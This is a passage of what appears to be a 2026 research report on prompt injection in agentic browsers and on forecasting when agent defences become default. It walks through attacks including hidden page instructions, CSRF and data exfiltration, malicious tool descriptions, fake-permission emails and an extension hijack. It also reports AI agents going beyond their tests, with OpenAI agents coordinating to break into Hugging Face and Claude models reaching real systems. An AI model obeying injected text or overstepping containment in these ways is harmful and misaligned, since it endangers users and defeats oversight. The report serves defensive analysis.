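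Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this kind of theft work in Atlas's Agent Mode. They also made the reverse work, with a malicious page stealing from a site framed inside it. The reverse attack is less dangerous in practice because many sites block framing and browsers often withhold login cookies from frames. X-Frame-Options and SameSite therefore still give some protection against a misled agent.

The researchers did not find a working injection for the other three products. Their basic test was mild, since the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas obeyed, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. But the refusals came from the models' training, and the researchers had not tried to write a sophisticated attack. The finding that four of the seven are exposed therefore describes what an attacker could do after a successful injection, not how often injections succeed.

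With those four products, an attacker could also revive CSRF by hiding an instruction that makes the agent open another site and submit a form there. SameSite doesn't prevent this, because the agent submits the form from the site itself, as the user would, so the browser attaches the cookies normally. Claude for Chrome is especially powerful because it is an extension that can run its own JavaScript in any page it can reach, including inside frames from other origins. Anthropic blocks it from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

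Several agents also mixed up information from different sites. Each test page said that a fictional Alice liked a certain animal, and near the end of the experiments Comet could list seven of the animals from past pages and conversations. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how this could go wrong without any injection. A user might visit a fake bank page with a false phone number, then ask the agent for the bank's number weeks later. By then the agent may have lost track of where the number came from.

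Gemini could probably read the frames because Chrome's first version lacked the read-only list in Parker's full design. A company can announce a boundary and ship only part of it under the same name, so the "first shipped" date makes adoption look faster than it was.

Some products were safer largely because their agents did less. Firefox's agent received only a page's main text, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Edge's Copilot could not act on pages, although it read other open tabs without asking.

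Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised users in April to be cautious with agentic features, and went further in their paper, recommending that people avoid them for now.

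Later research suggests the problem persisted. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, from June, tested five browsers and six models and found leaks even with no attacker present. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise a page in a text box on that page, and the summary would include text from another site's frame. The researchers' remedy, SOPGuard, labels what the agent reads with its origin and applies the same label to anything the agent writes from it. If the agent is about to put that text into a page from a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

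In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, SOPGuard removed every violation in the team's own benchmark and added only about 2% to 6% to running time. It still depends on users to read the prompts, and agents often have good reason to carry information between sites. *SPIDES* (2026), published in October with code hosted by Microsoft, similarly labels data and applies fixed rules to the agent's tools. It was tested on simulated websites. Both are research systems, and no major browser had yet adopted the stronger designs.

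### Old attacks through a new route

The security company Trail of Bits had reached similar conclusions in January 2026. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks on several products. The company did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

Some of these attacks closely follow older ones. In one, a malicious page contained a sign-in link for the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account. This is the login CSRF attack that Barth, Jackson and Mitchell described in 2008. In another attack, the agent opened a site where the user was logged in, found the user's name, and then visited a web address containing it. This worked because the agent's requests carried the user's cookies.

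Restricting the agent to approved domains did not reliably stop leaks. The team had the agent request a nonexistent address under an approved domain, such as John.wikipedia.org, which would reveal the name to anyone able to watch the computer's unencrypted address lookups. The team also leaked data through Google searches by adding rare search terms that an attacker could monitor.

Trail of Bits' main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation:

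- If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin.
- If it contains two or more, the agent may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced it.

These rules would stop the theft of the $480 in the earlier invoice example, but they would also stop the payment, because the agent could no longer open the bank's site after reading the electrician's page. Chrome's origin sets allow several relevant sites in one task, which makes the agent more useful but also makes attacks between those sites possible.

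As a quicker measure, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. The user would have to sign in again for tasks that need an account. The company also found that many agentic browsers run Chromium versions weeks or months behind on security patches, so an attacker could follow an injection with an ordinary browser exploit.

### Attack success rates in 2026

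Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. In its February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, success rates depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

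Newer models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April figures, compares Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview in browser tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, gives the June results for Claude Fable 5 in coding, and The Decoder, a news site, gives those for Claude Opus 5. The AI company Reflection reported tests of its own model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026).

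| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser use | 80.41%; 7.43% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use | 0.68%; 0% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same coding test | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
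| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Beam | Two in-house tests, no defence prompt | 3.1% and 3.6% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Mythos Preview without safeguards resisted attacks better than Opus 4.6 with them, so most of that improvement came from the model. Gray Swan, the security firm behind one of the tests, used the same measure for several models, so their results can be compared more directly. Attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

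Results from different tests can't be compared directly. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in February's coding test, while the newer Opus 4.8 let through 2.09% of attacks in the coding test reported in June. The later attacks were probably harder to block.

Even a score of zero on the 129 browser scenarios is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. Real attackers don't choose at random, and they can aim one message at many people. If a hidden line in a popular forum fooled one agent in 10,000, it would still affect about 100 of every million users whose agents read it.

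OpenAI's published claims are less specific. In September, it described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Google described Chrome's defences the same month without giving success rates.

Better training shares one advantage with a browser default, since everyone who uses the new model benefits without setting anything up. Mirror, Reflection's software for running Beam, also includes a short default policy telling the model to ignore instructions in tool output. Like any prompt, this policy doesn't limit what a fooled agent can do.

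### WebMCP

A restaurant's website can use WebMCP to offer agents a "book table" tool, so they don't have to guess which button to press. This could make defences such as CaMeL easier to apply to websites.

In June, Google opened WebMCP, an experimental feature, to developers as a time-limited trial in Chrome 149 (Google, 2026). It was still in trial when Google updated its advice to websites on September 1. The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* notes that the June 11 draft comes from a W3C community group and is not on W3C's standards track. Browsers and websites therefore don't have to adopt it.

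The protocol also creates new places to hide an injection. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from November 2025, gives the example of a weather tool whose description includes an instruction for the agent to reveal the user's location. A legitimate tool can also carry an attack, for example when a mail service returns the text of a malicious email.

Google (2026) advises developers to limit agents to the sites a task needs, and to have them ask the user before taking actions that change something. It recommends that agents assume a tool changes something unless the site has labelled it as read-only. Google also recommends spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated with adaptive attacks.

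All of this is advice, though Google says it may update the Chrome Web Store's policies as it learns more about agents. That could make some of the advice a requirement for agents distributed as extensions, but it would not affect agents built into other companies' browsers.

Google (2026) asks websites to label tools that return other people's content, such as comments, and tools with serious consequences, such as those that transfer money. As with CSP, the protection depends on each site's developers doing the work correctly, and a malicious site has no reason to label its tools honestly. The work may be lighter than with CSP, because one version of WebMCP requires only some extra attributes on a site's existing forms, according to Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*.

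One part of the draft is restrictive by default. Other websites cannot see or use a site's tools unless the site names those websites, much as CORS keeps data private until a server allows sharing.

### Attacks from outside

Researchers have repeatedly broken agentic browsers since 2025. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recounts an attack on Comet by the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker. The team hid instructions on a web page in white text on a white background. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, it acted on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

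Similar attacks still worked the following summer. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had got past the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet.

In September the researcher Gal Weizman disclosed BragJack, an attack that takes over the agent through a malicious browser extension. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists five affected products: Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The user must already have installed the extension. According to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026), the extension then intercepts traffic to the assistant and substitutes its own instructions. In the demonstration, the agent read local files and sent out summaries of the user's email.

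Google and Microsoft patched their browsers against BragJack, which exploited missing isolation between extensions and the agent. That isolation is ordinary software, so they could fix it with a patch. A company can't patch a model's tendency to follow instructions in a web page's text in the same way.

These were all demonstrations, so they can't be used to estimate how many users criminals have harmed. But Google warned in its June guidance that prompt injection attacks on the web are becoming more common.

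### Agents that broke out on their own

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident created more legal pressure than any other that year, though it involved no outside attacker. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

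Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

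In four other cases, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the internet connection to a configuration error. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

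Reliable network isolation would have helped in these incidents, but defences against prompt injection would not have helped in any of them, because no outsider had planted an instruction. In Anthropic's four cases, people had meant to isolate the models but set the test up wrongly, which is a well-known weakness of any protection that someone has to configure each time.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on November 16, 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case concerns how a developer contains its own agents during testing. A ruling against OpenAI would give companies a strong reason to improve that containment, but would put less direct pressure on browser makers to keep websites separate inside an agent.

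## Do the differences between browsers and agents make the web a poor guide?

The web's record is a useful base rate only if the things that delayed browser defences will also delay agent defences. Agents differ from browsers in ways that could lengthen or shorten the delay. A language model can't reliably tell instructions from data, which could delay good defences or leave them permanently incomplete. But a few companies control many of the most widely used agents and can update them centrally, which could bring defences much sooner. The web remains a reasonable guide to how long companies take to agree on a security boundary and turn it on, but a poorer guide to how much protection that boundary will give.

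### Can prompt injection be fully solved?

David C argues that prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection because parameterised queries can separate commands from data in a database, while a language model has no such separation. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises against using language models in systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

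*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that measured how well models keep instructions and data apart. GPT-4 scored 0.208 out of a possible 1. The paper also cites a benchmark in which more capable models were easier to fool with indirect injections. Both results concern older models, and Anthropic's browser tests showed that newer ones have improved greatly. A model can therefore get much better at resisting attacks without a strict internal boundary between instructions and data, but nobody can guarantee that it will resist the next attack.

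OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says published tests show partial risk reduction but no general solution.

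Browser defences never met that standard either. Attackers could still forge requests on some well-known sites after Chrome changed its cookie default, and XSS remains common. The milestones measure when people get a defence by default, which can happen long before the attack disappears.

### What the impossibility argument proves

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the most ambitious case that the problem is permanent. It argues that the usual picture of an attack as an instruction hidden in data is too narrow. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. The agent doesn't know whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such claims, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

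Their proof can be applied to the electrician's invoice. Suppose the invoice gives new bank details. In one case the electrician has changed banks, and in the other an attacker has altered the page. Everything the agent can see is identical, including the results of any checks it has made. Let *p* be the probability that it pays. Because the evidence is the same, *p* must be the same in both cases:

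- The chance of paying the attacker is *p*.
- The chance of refusing the real electrician is 1 − *p*.

The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. For example, an agent that always pays will pay the attacker every time, and refusing every payment would mean never paying the electrician.

The proof is correct, but it covers only cases that the agent cannot tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't show that such cases exist in every deployment. They extend the result to every possible set of checks, but only by assuming that each set leaves at least one ambiguous case. The proof also doesn't establish how common these cases are. If 990 of 1,000 ambiguous invoices were genuine, the theorem would give no basis for choosing between paying them all, which would send ten payments to attackers, and refusing them all, which would leave 990 bills unpaid.

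The proof also doesn't depend on any property of language models. It applies equally to a human bookkeeper, who can resolve the dilemma by phoning the electrician on a number already in the firm's records. This is consistent with the theorem, because a trustworthy check makes the two cases distinguishable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each kind of check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. They predict that ambiguous cases will become more common as agents act with less supervision, but this is not part of the proof.

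Browsers have faced the same trade-off. Some forms submitted from another site complete a login and others are forgeries, and the two can look alike to the browser. The Lax rule withholds the cookie from both, though Chrome makes an exception and sends it with both if the cookie is less than two minutes old. Chrome still turned the rule on for its users, so a protection can become a default even when it has an unavoidable trade-off.

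### Attacks through false context

Experiments in the same paper show that false claims are a practical problem for current models. The researchers wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply or made a neutral request. They ran two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter that looks for injections, on the emails. Given one email of each kind, the two versions would have rated the one with the false claim as more suspicious 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

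In another test, a model wrote emails to trick an assistant into sending a reply when its user had asked only for something like a summary. The attacking model had three attempts at each scenario and could revise its email up to 15 times in each attempt. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was a fake earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The same emails, without further changes, worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

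These figures overstate how vulnerable a well-designed product would be. The researchers told the assistant to send replies whenever it judged them appropriate, without asking the user, which removed the most obvious check. No software outside the model limited what the assistant could send. A system such as CaMeL would write its plan from the user's request for a summary, so the plan would not include sending email.

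A simple rule that external messages need the user's approval also helped in a test with no attacker. A colleague's email asked the assistant to do an authorised internal task and to contact someone outside the organisation, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated the rule, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. An email provider could enforce such a rule by default in software, without waiting for a model that judges every claim correctly.

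### Containing a fooled agent

An agent can be protected even if its model is sometimes fooled. Browsers let hostile scripts run but restrict what those scripts can reach, and David C recommends the same approach for agents. One rule he endorses, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the electrician's page, the agent could do only what the electrician may do, which does not include making payments from the firm's account.

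Like the rules Trail of Bits proposed, this one would stop the theft but also stop the agent from paying the bill. People use agents largely to carry information from one place to another, such as from an invoice to a bank, and the same-origin policy restricts this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes the same drawback in systems that process outside text in a separate context. These systems work, but they make it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources.

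Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) concludes from the University of Washington tests that agentic browsers hand the policy over to "the one component with no principled defense". That fits the worst products in those tests better than it fits agents in general, because Chrome's origin sets and similar limits operate outside the model. But an agent does need more exceptions to the policy than a browser does.

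The web handles useful exceptions by asking someone to authorise them. Under CORS, for example, an airline's server names the sites that may read its fares. But an agent has to work out its permissions from the user's request, which is often vague. OpenAI advises people to give narrow instructions rather than requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", and to consider staying logged out when a task doesn't need an account. This advice is sensible, but it leaves users with work that a platform-level defence should do.

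The forecast therefore depends partly on whether an agent's task requires it to cross a boundary. Limits that rarely interfere with a task, such as keeping an agent out of unrelated accounts, could spread quickly. Limits on what information it may carry from the invoice to the bank resemble the local network rule, which took more than a decade because it would have blocked some legitimate traffic.

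### Central updates and agents outside their reach

OpenAI's work on Atlas is some evidence that agent developers can act faster than browser makers once did. The company trained a model to search for injections by trial and error. In one attack the model found, a malicious email contains instructions to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and resigns on the user's behalf.

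OpenAI used attacks like this to train a new version of the agent's model, and by December 22, 2025 it had given that version to every Atlas user without any website having to change. But OpenAI didn't say how long the work took or how much the attacks' success rate fell, and researchers at LayerX got past Atlas's safeguards again in June 2026. A company can quickly update every user's agent with an incomplete defence, but it still has to find a better one.

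The P-256 deadline shows what a central decision can achieve when a replacement is ready. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, says the authority chose P-256 keys partly because their smaller signatures made connections faster. It accounts for about two-thirds of the affected certificates, so Google is imposing most of the work on itself. But authorities can replace P-256 with stronger keys that already work in browsers, while no agent defence can yet be swapped in as easily.

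Many agents are also outside the control of a few vendors. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their files and accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026. Stars are like bookmarks, so they indicate wide interest but don't count users. In the months after OpenClaw's release in November 2025, researchers catalogued over 100 security flaws in it, 46 of them rated high or critical. Pirch and colleagues found that running such agents safely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. CSP required the same, which left it weak on most websites.

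The tools that agents use come from many developers too. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, in November 2024. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers. The protocol launched without a way for servers to check who was connecting, and its maintainers added one in March 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Four months is very fast for a change to a specification, though that doesn't show how soon servers adopted the change. Checking who is connecting also doesn't stop a server from hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description, an attack that researchers disclosed in April 2025.

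### Less old content to keep working

Browser makers had to avoid breaking websites that had depended on the old rules for years. Agents are new, so less depends on exactly what they may do, which is a plausible reason to expect faster changes. The evidence is indirect, however, because no study discussed here measures how many everyday uses of agents a stricter default would break. The closest evidence is from benchmarks such as AgentDojo, where FIDES cut completion of the banking tasks by nearly half. Those losses came from the tasks themselves, so they would occur even if no older product depended on the agent's behaviour.

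The advantage may also be temporary. Pirch and colleagues report that online marketplaces already offered more than a million skills for OpenClaw-style agents. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes packaged with software, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. If skills come to rely on unrestricted access to files and commands, restricting that access later will break some of them, so developers have a reason to set strict defaults early.

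### Faster releases

*Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) announced that Chrome would move from a new version every four weeks to one every two, starting with version 153 on September 8, 2026. Version 154 followed on September 22 and fixed 108 security flaws, 11 of them in the most severe category, according to 窓の杜. Version 164, which will enforce the P-256 ban, should be out by March 2027. At the old pace, the ten releases after 154 would have taken 40 weeks instead of 20, and version 164 would have arrived in late June.

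This helps most with ordinary bugs, because attackers can study a fix in Chrome's public code before users receive it. It does much less for a change that might break websites. If a new default needed six successive releases for testing and rollout, the new schedule would cut the wait from 24 weeks to 12. By comparison, CSRF took 19 years to get a default defence, and most of that time passed before anyone had published the SameSite design. Chrome 80 shipped with the new cookie rule switched off, and Google then paused the rollout from April to July 2020 because of the pandemic.

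Companies can update a model on their own servers without waiting for a browser release. They can also withdraw a change quickly, as Mozilla did with its cookie default. Mason and Ravichandran say automated AI tools are helping to increase the number of flaws that Chrome has to fix, so part of the new speed only keeps up with a growing workload.

### AI that rewrites old code

AI could speed up the part of web security that has taken the most labour. A coding agent could search a whole site for inline scripts, make the changes a strict CSP requires and test the result. In principle, this could help small shops with no security staff.

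None of the four web cases measures that benefit. SameSite and most of the move to HTTPS came before capable coding agents existed, and the P-256 replacement depends mainly on automatic certificate renewal. CSP is the obvious place to look for an effect, because so much of the work remains. In 2026 most sites still had no policy or a weak one, which suggests that AI has not yet removed the obstacle. But the adoption figures don't show how many developers tried using AI, so they aren't a good test of what it could do.

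Adopting an agent defence would be a different kind of migration, because it involves settling what the agent should be allowed to do as well as rewriting software. AI will probably save more time on the rewriting. Developers could ask it to connect an existing agent to a safer tool interface or draft rules for the agent, but someone would still have to decide which supplier records to trust and when a payment needs approval. If a model makes those decisions from material an attacker can influence, the attacker gets another way to attack the agent.

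### How soon did security guidance arrive?

Agents could be compared with other technologies instead of the web. Zhang and colleagues compare them with three and find that agents received official attention much sooner.

| Technology | Starting event | Ending event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | First documented in 1998 | OWASP Top 10, 2004 | 6 years |
| Mobile apps | iPhone launched in 2007 | OWASP Mobile Top 10, 2014 | 7 years |
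| Connected devices | Mirai botnet in 2016 | Government measures, 2020 | About 4 years |
| Agents | MCP launched in November 2024 | First government framework for agents, January 2026 | 14 months |

The intervals start and end with different kinds of events. The starting events include a published attack, two product launches and a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Some intervals end with a list from a nonprofit and others with government action. The agent interval begins with MCP, although Greshake and colleagues had already attacked real applications in 2023. Counting from their work would make it between two and three years, or slightly more.

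Security organisations have still responded faster to agents when we compare matching events. OWASP published a top-ten list for agents in December 2025, 13 months after MCP's launch, while its mobile list came seven years after the iPhone. The time from the first published attack to an OWASP list was six years for SQL injection and less than three for indirect prompt injection. The faster response may be because these organisations already existed and knew what to look for.

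But on the web, published guidance came long before default protection. OWASP published its first list six years after the first account of SQL injection. By David C's dating, better defaults took hold only around 2020, about 22 years after that account. An industry group recommended moving away from SHA-1 in 2011, and Chrome and Firefox finished removing it in 2017. The US government helped publish a warning about XSS in 2000, and most sites still lack a strong defence. The 14-month figure suggests that people recognised the danger early, but it doesn't measure how long it will take to protect users.

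### Agents as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues propose operating systems as a closer comparison. They treat the language model as a computer user who might fall for a phishing message or install malicious software. The agent's runtime, the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests, acts as the kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to files and hardware. The kernel enforces its rules whatever the user does, and the researchers argue that a runtime should do the same even if an attacker controls the model.

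Much of the design work for agents is therefore already done. An operating system keeps programs in separate areas of memory, so a program that receives another's output can't read the rest of that program's data. But in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the tools put their results into one shared model context, so a malicious result from one tool could influence the next. The researchers suggest giving each tool a fresh context that contains only the data it needs.

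Some agents have already borrowed other protections. IronClaw limits the web addresses that certain tools can contact, and NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the computer. Both appeared within months of OpenClaw's release, which suggests that developers can ship known techniques quickly. But OpenClaw users don't get those protections unless they switch products or add them.

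The operating-system comparison is more useful for choosing defences than for forecasting when they will arrive, because Pirch and colleagues don't measure how long the older protections took to become standard. It also doesn't solve the invoice problem. A runtime can stop a weather tool from reading the manager's email, but file permissions don't show whether an account number belongs to the electrician. Operating systems don't stop a deceived person from paying a fraudster either. Companies handle that risk separately by checking new payees and requiring a second person to approve payments.

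## What timeline does the record support for agent defences?

Companies will probably turn on boundaries around their agents before they agree on a common standard or make prompt injection rare. This report estimates a 35–65% chance that most leading agent products will have such boundaries on by default by the end of 2028, and a 55–80% chance by the end of 2031. The web record alone would suggest a longer wait, since in the seven web cases with usable dates, no defence became the default within ten years of the first account of the attack. The estimates for agents are higher mainly because workable designs already exist and a few companies can switch them on.

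### Every web case in one table

As before, a defence counts as on by default once Chrome enables it for ordinary users. A plus sign marks a wait that had not ended by December 2026.

| Fix | Attack described | Defence specified | First shipped | On by default | Years from attack | Years from design | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local network permission | By July 2014 | July 2014 | September 2021 (HTTP sites only) | October 2025 | 11 | 11 | Finished |
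| SHA-1 removal | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 (warnings) | January 2017 | 12 | 7 | Finished |
| SameSite | 2001 | 2016 | 2016 | August 2020 | 19 | 4 | Finished |
| Visited-link partitioning | February 2002 | September 2023 | 2010 (partial fix) | April 2025 | 23 | 1.6 | Finished |
| HTTPS | By 1995 | 1995 | Mid-1990s | October 2026 | 31 | 31 | Finished |
| X-Frame-Options | 2008 | 2009 | 2009 | Never | 18+ | 17+ | Unfinished |
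| CSP | February 2000 | About 2010 | About 2010 | Never | 26+ | 16+ | Unfinished |
| P-256 removal | December 2026 | December 2026 | Not yet | Planned for March 2027 | 0+ | 0+ | Unfinished |
| Site Isolation | January 2018 or earlier | Before 2018 | Before 2018 | 2018 | Unclear | Unclear | Finished, not counted |
| CORS | No single attack | By 2011 | By 2011 | Sharing is off unless allowed | None | None | Not counted |
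| XSS filters | February 2000 | About 2008 | About 2008 | Yes, then withdrawn | None | None | Abandoned |
| DANE | Undated | 2012 | Not in a major browser | Never | None | None | Abandoned |
| Key pinning | Undated | Undated | Undated | Never | None | None | Abandoned |
| Third-party cookie removal | Undated | January 2020 | 2024 (1% of users) | Never | None | None | Abandoned in 2025 |

Some of these dates depend on which event is counted. The HTTPS count starts with Netscape's 1995 draft, so 31 years is a minimum. The X-Frame-Options count starts in 2009 rather than with its 2013 standards document, because two browsers had already built it by then. For SHA-1, the design date is the year official advice against using it began. Trusted Types is part of the CSP case and HSTS is part of the HTTPS case, so neither has its own row.

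Of the four main cases, only HTTPS has passed 90% coverage, and one case is too few to calculate a typical wait for near-universal protection.

### Counting from the attack

The five finished cases took a median of 19 years from the first description of the attack. That figure leaves out X-Frame-Options and CSP, which are still unfinished after 18 and 26 years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, includes unfinished cases by counting the years observed so far.

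The method estimates S(t), the share of cases still waiting after t years:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every finishing time up to t

Here n is the number of unfinished cases still under observation just before a given time, and d is the number that finish at that time. If observation of a case ends before it finishes, it leaves n without counting in d. The P-256 case leaves at zero years, before any case has finished, so it doesn't affect the result.

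| Years since attack described | Cases waiting (n) | What happens | 1 − d/n | Share still waiting, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | Local network permission finishes | 6/7 | 86% |
| 12 | 6 | SHA-1 removal finishes | 5/6 | 71% |
| 18 | 5 | X-Frame-Options leaves the count | No change | 71% |
| 19 | 4 | SameSite finishes | 3/4 | 54% |
| 23 | 3 | Visited-link partitioning finishes | 2/3 | 36% |
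| 26 | 2 | CSP leaves the count | No change | 36% |
| 31 | 1 | HTTPS finishes | 0/1 | 0% |

The estimated median wait is 23 years, the point at which the share still waiting first falls below half. If prompt injection followed the same pattern from 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described its indirect form, a default defence would arrive around 2046.

The estimate reaches zero in the last row only because the longest-running case happened to finish, so it doesn't show that every fix arrives within 31 years. The method also assumes that an unfinished case that leaves the count is as likely to finish as those that remain. This is doubtful for CSP, since a strict policy on every site would break a large part of the web.

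All seven fixes in the table took more than ten years to become defaults, but seven cases are too few to rule out a default defence against prompt injection in its first ten years. Even if each fix had a 35% chance of arriving within a decade, all seven would take longer about 5% of the time, assuming they were independent.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a less extreme estimate. If an event has happened in S of T trials, its estimated chance of happening in the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). With no successes in seven cases, the estimated chance of a default within ten years is 1/9, or 11%.

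### Counting from the design

Much of the delay in the web cases came before anyone had published a workable design. SameSite, for example, took 15 years to appear as a defence against CSRF. Agent security is past that stage, because Willison proposed the two-model pattern in 2023 and several stronger designs followed. The time from design to default is therefore a better guide than the total delay to when companies will turn boundaries on.

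On this count, four of the seven cases finished within 11 years (after 1.6, 4, 7 and 11 years). That left 43% unfinished, so the median is 11 years instead of 23. Of the other three, HTTPS took 31 years, and two are still unfinished after more than 15 years each.

A short wait after a design can follow a long period in which nobody made the problem a priority, as happened with visited links.

The calculation also leaves out abandoned designs. It is more accurate to count them permanently as designs that never finish, like the textbook teams in Kahneman's story that gave up, so their starting dates don't matter. Treating them as unfinished cases would wrongly assume that they might still have succeeded at the usual rate.

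Including the four abandoned designs, there are 11 cases, of which seven (64%) had not become standard after 11 years. HTTPS became standard at 31 years, when it was one of five cases left, so the share falls by a fifth to 51%. Because the share never reaches half, there is no median time to becoming standard.

Those figures describe individual designs. When one defence against an attack fails, another can replace it, so abandoned designs matter more to a forecast about a specific system, such as CaMeL or SOPGuard, than to a forecast that *some* boundary will become standard.

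### The elapsed-time rule

A simpler method uses only how long people have already waited. After t years without an event, the chance that it happens within s more years is s/(s + t). Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, 4.25 years before December 2026. The rule gives a 32% chance of a default defence within two more years (2/6.25) and 54% within five (5/9.25). The chance reaches 50% after another 4.25 years, in early 2031.

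Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive this formula because forecasts from the original rule change depending on whether time is counted in years or decades, and they shouldn't. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%.

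Their solution treats the event as arriving at a constant but unknown rate λ per year:

1. If the rate is λ, the chance of no event in the next s years is e^(−λs).
2. After t years with no event, the rule gives each possible rate a weight of t·e^(−λt), so high rates become less plausible as the wait gets longer.
3. Averaging the chance in step 1 over those weights gives t/(t + s) for no event, and therefore s/(s + t) for an event.

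The weights in step 2 include one imaginary success in addition to the observed data. Without it, the formula would give a 0% chance to any event that had never happened. The rule assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else relevant and that the event will happen eventually, since the chance approaches 100% as s grows.

These assumptions don't fit security fixes well. An earthquake can happen in any year, but people have to design, test and release a browser default and fix whatever it breaks. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed.

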